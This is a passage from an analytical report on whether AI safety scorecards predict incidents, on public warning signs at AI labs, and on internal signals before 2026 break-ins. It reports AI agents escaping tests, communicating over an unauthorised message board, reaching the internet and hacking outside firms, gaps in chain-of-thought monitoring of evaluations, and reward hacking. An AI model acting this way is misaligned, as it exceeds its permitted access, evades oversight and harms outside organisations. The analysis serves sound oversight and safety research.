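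xAI received another F for current harms in July 2026, but by then the reviewers had read about the images under the new indicator for major incidents. An analyst who included that grade in a test of the scorecard would be using the incident to predict itself. The same problem affects xAI's overall score, which fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, since xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time.

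### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta confirmed a similar case on 6 August after a news site had reported it (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

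The table sets these and other cases beside the winter scores, whose evidence ended on 8 November 2025.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | What later became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it |
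| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | A model broke into three companies during testing | Google disclosed it in September |
| xAI | 1.17 | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | The images appeared on X |
| Meta | 1.10 | A model exploited a security flaw during a test | A news site reported it |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | An agent in training opened a connection to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency | Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper |

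The winter scores would have predicted break-ins during testing worse than chance. The four companies with break-ins, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, ranked first, second, third and sixth of eight. If each is paired with each of the other four companies, the company with the break-in had the better score in 14 of the 16 pairs. By the next edition Meta had risen to fourth, so the four companies with break-ins had the four highest scores.

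Some of the practices that earn companies good grades also create opportunities for a break-in, though the grades themselves presumably don't cause one. Reviewers reward companies for testing whether their models can hack and for bringing in outside testers. In July 2026 they gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment because these companies offered little or nothing to assess. A company that runs no hacking tests avoids the risk of a model escaping during one, but its customers may later discover what the model can do.

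The four cases are also not independent. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular described the breaches as a single issue, so statistically they are closer to one event than four. They are better evidence of which companies hired Irregular than of which were careless.

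### OpenAI's lead in risk assessment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment in the July 2026 index, with OpenAI narrowly first. Reviewers credited OpenAI with testing for the widest range of risks and working with varied outside testers. The report also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies that had disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it acknowledged that testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

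A reader who saw only the grade would have missed this warning, which was visible only because OpenAI had answered the question. Another company might have had the same weakness and avoided the criticism by not answering.

The advice concerned the right stage of development, since the incident happened before OpenAI's models were released to the public. But it did not cover the safeguard that failed. The models escaped from a test, and testing them earlier would not have helped if the testing environment could not contain them. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers whether a company isolates its tests from the internet.

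The indicator closest to the later incidents covers how companies monitor and control models in internal use. It belongs to the existential safety domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Given those incidents, the low grades were reasonable, but they are of little use for deciding which company to inspect first because every company did badly.

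### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on several things besides how safely a company works:

published incidents = tasks × failures per task × share found × share published

Suppose a careful company's agents do a million tasks and fail twice in every 100,000. The company finds 80 percent of the 20 failures and publishes three-quarters of those, so the public learns of 12. A careless company's agents do 200,000 tasks and fail five times as often, which also makes 20 failures. That company finds 20 percent of them and publishes a quarter of those, so the public learns of one. Someone who compared only the published totals would conclude that the careless company was twelve times as safe.

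The number of incidents a company has depends partly on how many tasks its models run. Anthropic's search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about two per 100,000. A company whose models broke out five times as often would still have a 59 percent chance of having no incidents in 5,000 runs. The number of users matters in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute lists several lawsuits and investigations over deaths in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part. A chatbot with a hundredth of the users could be just as dangerous without attracting any lawsuits or investigations.

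Companies may find only a small share of incidents unless someone makes an effort to look. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Its first search also missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that staff came across them in August and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's count rose by a third because it had searched more records, not because its tests had become more dangerous.

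Whether and when an incident becomes public also depends on the company, unless outsiders report it first. The four companies that heard from Irregular in late July disclosed their incidents up to seven weeks apart. A count of disclosed incidents at the end of August would have shown none for Google and three for Anthropic. For some attempts, it is also not confirmed which company's agents were responsible. The research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried and apparently failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

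Model capability affects the failure rate. Two equally careless companies could leave the same kind of internet connection open by mistake, and only the one whose model was good enough at hacking would have a break-in. A fair comparison would adjust for capability, but the adjustment shouldn't excuse the break-in, because a company that builds a more capable model has a greater duty to contain it.

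The published cases may be a small part of the total. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many may turn out to be harmless. Until the investigations finish, nobody can say whether the published cases are typical, and the results could change a company's ranking a great deal.

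### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects submitted reports, mostly from the press, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Both are therefore likely to include a chatbot insulting a celebrity, but they usually omit incidents such as an agent deleting an employee's files inside an AI lab, unless the company publishes the case.

The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) shows how hard it is to count incidents, even in a well-documented case. This single entry covers all three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed. An analyst could instead count six incidents, one for each test run involved, or at least 15, because one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, so a researcher would want to check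 the details against Anthropic's own account.

A test of whether grades predict incidents should use the date each incident happened. The OECD entry is dated 1 September, but Anthropic disclosed the three cases on 30 July, and the earliest happened in April. Sorting by the entry's date would place all three after the institute's summer 2026 grades, although at least one happened before the reviewers received their evidence. Anthropic's fourth case happened even earlier. Those two cases should be compared with the winter grades.

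People compiling an incident database also have to decide what kinds of event count against a company. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, banned the accounts and published a report. The Future of Life Institute lists this as a major safety incident, though it also assesses how the company responded. A simple count of incidents would treat this case the same as one a company tried to conceal, and would give companies a reason to stop publishing such reports.

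### How to test a scorecard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk but does not test it. The Future of Life Institute's account of its method doesn't include a test of whether grades predict incidents either. A fair test would need to avoid the problems with disclosure, dates and exposure, and could work like this:

1. The graders publish their scores before the test period begins, leaving out the indicator for past incidents.
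2. Researchers define the outcome in advance, such as an agent trying to reach a computer outside its permitted limits, and count each case by the date on which it happened.
3. One outside team searches the same number of randomly chosen agent records at every company, with the same tools.
4. The team calculates a failure rate for each company, and other researchers compare the rates with the scores.

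The third step matters most because it stops companies from improving their record by looking less hard or publishing less. The outcome also has to be fairly common. If break-ins occur in two runs out of 100,000, a sample of 50,000 records would contain one on average, which is too few to compare companies. If agents try to leave their permitted network once in 1,000 runs, the same sample would contain about 50 attempts. A company with twice the rate would have about 100, and chance would very rarely produce a difference that large.

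Nine companies form 36 pairs. If the scores were unrelated to failure rates, the better-graded company would have the lower failure rate in about 18 pairs. Chance alone would produce 27 or more such pairs only about 4 percent of the time, so 27 would be a reasonable pass mark. The researchers should decide in advance which one score to test. If they tested the overall score and all six domain scores, and these were independent, at least one would pass by chance about a quarter of the time.

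The scorecard should also predict incidents better than simpler measures do, such as a company's failures in the previous year or the capability of its models. At chemical plants, past incidents predicted later ones far better than a staff survey did. If a list of the companies with the most capable models predicted break-ins better than seven experts with 37 indicators, a regulator would do better to use the list.

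Companies would have to give the outside team access, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree, but a regulator could require it. Such access is feasible. After its break-ins, Anthropic began arranging for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review all the transcripts from the incidents.

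## Warning signs outsiders can see at AI companies

Until outside teams can search AI companies' records, most people have to judge a company by what it publishes and what its staff say in public. From these sources, they can spot five possible warning signs of an accident: the company weakens a safety commitment, spends less time testing models before release, publishes safety reports late or not at all, loses safety staff, or restricts what staff may say. Sensible companies sometimes do these things too, so observers also need a way to recognise the harmless cases.

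### Weakened safety commitments

If a company has publicly promised to stop training whenever its safeguards fall behind, an executive who wants to continue has to break that promise. Once the company drops the promise, the executive only has to win an argument, probably close to a deadline and against colleagues who can't prove that the model is dangerous. The night before *Challenger* launched, Thiokol engineers likewise argued against the flight but couldn't prove that it was unsafe.

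METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published safety frameworks in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that four of those eight companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare the versions themselves.

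The timing and content of each revision to a company's safety promises are more informative than a count of the promises it has weakened. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework to weaken, so a count would make them look steadier than the four companies that made promises and then weakened them.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposes a test based on when a company revises its safety framework and what it changes. If the company is learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make its danger thresholds stricter or more carefully qualified. If it is drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench the clauses that let it adjust to competitors. Barkett and colleagues have not run the test. Anthropic is a good company to try it on because it published the first such framework and keeps the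 old versions online with a dated log of changes.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models became more capable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

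Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

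The table summarises the main revisions, using Anthropic's (2026) log and the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Reasonable people could classify some changes differently.

| Version | Main changes | Stricter or looser | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations instead of three. New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed | A three-month schedule led to rushed tests |
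| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes. No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and the main risks don't depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more pause pledge. New risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Ambiguous tests, politics and competition |
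| 3.1, April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | A better match to the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see complete risk reports. Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mixed | Some material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

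### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models existed before the results came in. Second, the political climate had shifted towards economic competition and away from safety rules. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could provide the most demanding safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

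Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

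Version 3.0 kept two conditions for delay, both limited to models that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams. Anthropic would delay such a model if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors at that level had strong safety measures that Anthropic did not yet match. Neither condition covers a close competitor with weak safety measures, which is when people would most want somebody to slow down. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which states an intention but no condition that outsiders could check.

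Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the old policy bound the company to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

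Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They relay the argument that if passing a threshold forces a company into a costly pause, the company has a reason to find that its model hasn't passed. A strict pledge can therefore make a company's own measurements less trustworthy, which matters to anyone who uses pledges as an indicator. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

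They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they don't expect a candid risk report to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reporting.

### Learning or drift

The timing of version 3.0 doesn't clearly show whether the change reflects learning or drift. Ambiguous test results are new safety information, which suggests learning. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic did apply stricter safeguards in ambiguous cases. Ambiguous tests justify a weaker pledge only when combined with the arguments about politics and competitors, which suggest drift. However, Anthropic did not point to any particular move by a competitor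 that would explain why it acted in February 2026.

The direction of the changes looks more like drift. In 2023, competitors' behaviour mattered only in an extreme emergency. In 2024 it mattered in a wider range of cases, and by 2026 it determined most of what Anthropic would do about its riskiest future models. This is the entrenchment that Barkett and colleagues describe.

The disclosure rules moved the other way. Anthropic now publishes its reasons for going ahead with a model, and its risk reports can cover models used only internally. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The safety goals are not binding and Anthropic grades its own progress, but it preserves the old wording in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so outsiders can see whether it made a goal easier. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its own biological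 weapons safeguards at least as well as the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic reported meeting it in October, ahead of the January 2027 target.

Version 2.2 shows a gap in the test. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect. Its argument about insiders may well be right, but the change followed neither a competitor's move nor an obvious safety finding, and it came just as the requirement was about to constrain the company. NASA similarly waived its rule requiring a backup seal soon after listing the booster joint as critical. An observer should therefore also ask whether a company tends to loosen requirements shortly before they apply.

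Timing is weak evidence that competition prompted a policy revision, because AI companies have competitive news all the time. Suppose that rivals make one important move a month on average, at random times. Then 63 percent of all dates will fall within 30 days after such a move, and about five of Anthropic's eight revisions would do so by chance. Seven or more would do so about 14 percent of the time, and all eight about 3 percent of the time, so a single company's history could rarely show whether competition prompted its revisions. Researchers would do better to pool the revisions of all twelve frameworks and define the competitive events in advance. People who did not know the dates could then judge whether each change made the policy stricter or looser.

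On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay might be extended if the company was not satisfied by January. This is evidence against the simplest prediction of drift, that a company which abandons its pause pledge will stop pausing.

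Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence than a pause under the old policy would have been, because the company chose its length and can end it at any time. The delay also followed months of criticism from safety researchers, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the news, so caution may have cost it little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the field to slow down. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic published what had improved before it started training.

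Overall, Anthropic seems to have weakened its promises about what it will do, but improved its promises about what it will disclose based on what it has learned. Coding the whole rewrite as a single "weakened commitment" would miss the improvement in disclosure.

### Less time for testing

Short tests tend to miss rare problems. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 test runs, and a team can complete 500 runs a day. The team has a 39 percent chance of seeing the behaviour within one day and a 99 percent chance within ten days. The team also needs time to work out why the model did it, and engineers need time to fix it.

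In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety evaluations that used to take months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. This could be true, because a team whose software runs ten times as many tests a day can do ten weeks' worth of testing in one week.

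The number of days spent on testing is less informative than what testers finished. If a company has become more efficient, its reports should cover at least as many kinds of test as before, and outside testers should say that they completed what they had planned. If the company is rushing, testers will describe work they had to leave out, or will finish after people have started using the model. OpenAI's admission that some outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use is a sign of rushing.

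An observer should also distinguish how long a company spends on each evaluation from how long it waits between them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three, so that its teams could do each one properly. The change probably improved each evaluation, but it also increased the time in which a model could acquire a dangerous ability before anyone checked.

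A published minimum wait would make this sign much easier to monitor. Amodei has proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Two weeks may be too short to find much, but outsiders could at least ask for the start and end dates.

### Late or missing safety reports

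One warning sign is a safety report that comes out after the model launches, or not at all. A company that has to publish the report at launch must first collect its test results and decide what they mean. If it publishes later, outsiders can't object until people are already using the model, and staff who find a problem while writing the report will have to argue for withdrawing a product. A missing report may also mean that nobody did the tests.

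xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 is one example. Google had done something similar that March, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. This would be a good reason if only a few testers had been able to use the model, but Google had opened it to the public within days.

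When a company publishes its report after launching a model, the test dates help show whether it was slow to write up the results or hadn't run the tests before launch. If it tested the model in February, launched it in March and published the report in April, its managers probably saw the results before the launch. Tests run in April can't have influenced the decision to launch. Few reports give a date for each test, though providing them would take companies almost no effort.

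Publishing on time is weak evidence of safe practice, because a company can meet a deadline with a thin report, and a longer, later one may contain better evidence. Anthropic made a related trade-off in version 3.4 of its policy, which lets a risk report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make the reports more thorough, and a lag of up to a month seems acceptable if the reports clearly state the date they describe.

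### Departures of safety staff

When experienced safety researchers leave, the company loses people who might have noticed a problem and had the standing to object. Outsiders may also learn something from their reasons for leaving that they could not learn otherwise. Counting departures has some statistical support. The number of engineers who had left was one of the measures that helped identify failure-prone files in Windows Vista, although those engineers had not necessarily left over safety.

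Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. MPR News reported that he was worried about unsafe development practices and thought people were underestimating what AI could do (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Nolan reported that other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of public attention over the following days,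 when chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown (*AISN #81*, 2026).

Current staff agree with Coxon, which makes it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee. But he warned about AI companies in general, so his warning does little to show which company is most likely to have an accident.

People also leave because they are tired, have made enough money or want to work on something else, and large teams lose more people for these reasons. If a company has 300 safety researchers and 15 percent leave each year, outsiders could read about 45 departures. A company that loses six of its 20 safety researchers has a much worse problem, since 30 percent have left, but it gets far less news coverage. Observers should therefore compare rates, and check whether safety staff leave faster than other staff at the same company. Where they go also matters, because a researcher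 who joins another company's safety team has probably not given up on the work.

Safety headcount can also mislead outsiders, because a team can grow quickly while losing some of the people best able to judge the quality of its work. By November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. But several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before.

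Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting the public statements of people who left between 2024 and 2026 and placing them on the same timeline as policy revisions and competitive events. If several people independently described the same decline in standards, that would be evidence of drift. But former colleagues read each other's posts, and people who leave after a famous resignation can repeat the explanation it gave. Statements that mention a specific decision and date would be more useful, because other people could confirm them.

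### Restrictions on speaking out

A company that punishes criticism is less likely to hear about its own problems. Punishing criticism can also hide the other warning signs, because staff who have signed a broad agreement not to criticise their employer may leave without explaining why, and outsiders may assume they had no complaints.

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In one case, in March 2025, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting a memoir that criticised the company. The book is mostly about how Facebook's leaders behaved, so the case is better evidence of how Meta treats critics than of how it tests its models.

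The wording of a company's agreement with departing staff usually shows whether it is meant to protect secrets or to prevent criticism. Companies should stop staff from publishing details that would help someone build a biological weapon or steal a model, but this requires only a ban on revealing particular information, not a general ban on criticism. Many employers in other industries also ask departing staff not to disparage them. Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. An observer can ask other companies to make the same promise in writing.

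Conduct is better evidence than wording. When a senior employee publicly agrees with a departing critic, as Hubinger did, it shows that staff feel able to disagree, provided the company does not punish them later. If nobody at a company of several thousand people ever criticises its safety work, fear is a more likely explanation than unanimous approval.

A company can also limit what its staff know. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version. Its concern about leaks is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the public report leaves out something important. The change would be less worrying if the 200 included non-managers who had criticised earlier reports.

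### What companies must now disclose

Governments have started to require some of this information. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As METR quotes it, the law requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

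SB 53 requires developers to report some information to the state instead of the public. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also prohibits contracts that would stop employees who work on these risks from telling the authorities about a serious danger.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it. Companies that sign agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They give the EU's AI Office their framework, a report on the safety and security of each model, and an explanation of how and why they changed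 the framework. They have to publish much less, mainly summaries where these are needed to manage the risks.

SB 53 makes late and missing reports much easier to check because it sets a due date. If a large developer launches a frontier model without a report, an outsider can point to the missed deadline rather than argue about whether the company broke the spirit of a voluntary promise.

Weakened commitments become somewhat easier to check because researchers will have a dated justification for each material change. These justifications can help them test whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because its standards drifted, although companies will prefer to cite safety evidence rather than competition as the reason. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may be able to drop a promise that appears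 only in its Responsible Scaling Policy without having to explain why. A legal duty to comply also gives every company a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the binding document. Observers should compare the two documents and note which promises appear only in the voluntary one.

The new rules help less with the remaining signs. Staff in California have more protection if they report to the authorities, but SB 53 does not give them a general right to speak to the press, and outsiders still can't read their contracts. Reports on outside evaluators may show that testing was rushed, but companies don't have to publish how many days the testing took. Neither the law nor the code requires a company to disclose how many safety researchers have left.

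### The five signs rated

Nobody has shown that any of these signs predicts incidents at AI companies, so the last column relies on case studies and on evidence from other industries.

| Sign | Visibility from outside | Ease of faking or hiding | Evidence that it predicts anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened safety commitments | High where a company publishes every version, none where it has no framework | Moderate. A company can keep a strong promise that it does not intend to honour | Weak. NASA waived its own rules before *Challenger*, but all four leading AI companies have weakened their pledges, so the sign hardly separates them |
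| Less time for testing | Low, and mostly through leaks and outside testers | Easy. A company can start the clock early or run easier tests | Weak. The mechanism is convincing, but nobody has compared testing time with later incidents |
| Late or missing safety reports | High, especially under SB 53 | Lateness is hard to hide, but a thin report is easy to publish on time | Very weak. xAI skipped a report before its image scandal, which is a single case |
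| Departures of safety staff | Moderate. Prominent people announce it and others leave quietly | Moderate. New hires can hide the loss of experienced staff | Weak to moderate. Staff turnover helped to predict bugs in Windows Vista |
| Restrictions on staff speaking out | Low until someone breaks an agreement or a dispute becomes public | Easy. A good written policy can coexist with reprisals | Weak. Inquiries found that staff feared reprisals at OceanGate and on the *Deepwater Horizon*, but careful companies may also have strict contracts |

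## Warning signs known inside AI companies before the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed beforehand. None of the warning signs visible to outsiders would have revealed what staff already knew by early July. With the account, we can ask which internal indicators could have given warning and which look obvious only in hindsight.

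### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI ran each agent as a separate attempt at ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another or use the internet. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the message board |
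| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found an administrator-level break-in there | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access |
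| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and they connected them with the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July |

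The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to act before the break-in, counting from the first sighting, two weeks from the June alert and four days from when the tests resumed.

OpenAI's blog post concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report, released the same day, says only that they "could have". The blog post's wording means that staff misjudged the evidence they had, while the report's leaves open the possibility that they judged it reasonably and were unlucky. "Could" seems fair for late May, when one team had seen something odd, but "should" fits better by 6 July, when responders had found an administrator-level break-in.

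### Monitors that did not cover the tests

Before July, OpenAI had automated monitors reading its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitors covered many important training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in the incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

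OpenAI could have found this gap at any time by comparing its list of agent runs with the monitors' logs, the kind of check that Leveson's method calls for. Companies should report coverage separately for the agents that could do the most damage, because an overall average can hide a gap among them. If monitors cover 95 percent of a company's agent runs, for example, the other 5 percent could be hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off.

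A company has a good reason to turn off the filters that block dangerous requests when it runs a hacking test, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads what the agents are doing, since the monitor doesn't change the test result.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

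### Who heard about the alerts

The responders on 27 June correctly worked out that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although at least two groups inside OpenAI had seen it by then. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. A company can look for it before an accident by checking who received each alert and whether any of those people could stop the work.

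It is harder to say how alarming the June alert should have looked. The employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" at OpenAI. If staff saw agents misbehave in tests every week, one more case would have seemed routine, as O-ring damage did at NASA. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff received in May and June, so outsiders can't work out how often such alerts were followed by an incident.

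Even a fairly weak warning can justify a pause if the pause causes little delay. Suppose one in 20 such warnings would lead to a break-in if staff ignored it, and each pause delays a test by a day. Pausing every time would add a total of 20 days of delay for each break-in prevented. By comparison, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, five weeks after the company discovered the July break-in.

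OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause, but only if the system had graded it as one of the most severe. An auditor should therefore check how a company grades its alerts as well as how fast it answers them.

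### A near miss that did not stop the work

The outage was a near miss. Agents had disabled a service, and someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, but no outside organisation had yet been seriously harmed. OpenAI's security staff quickly dealt with the part of the problem they recognised by blocking the known route, removing the exposed credentials and rebuilding the service.

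They treated it as a security fault and did not establish why the agents had behaved that way. The repair also wiped the message board, which may have made the problem look solved. When the tests restarted, agents of the same kind had the same reasons to look for another route, and they found one in about a day.

The useful indicator is what a company requires before it restarts a stopped run. It could require staff to write down what the agents were trying to achieve, and someone outside the testing team to agree that the fix addresses it. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The length of the downtime would be less informative, since a company can spend two weeks fixing the wrong problem.

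### Rewards for cheating

A model trained by reinforcement learning repeats whatever earned it a reward. If it finds an unintended way to score well, such as copying a hidden answer, it may learn to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking and have known about it for at least a decade. OpenAI found a case in which a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The model gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

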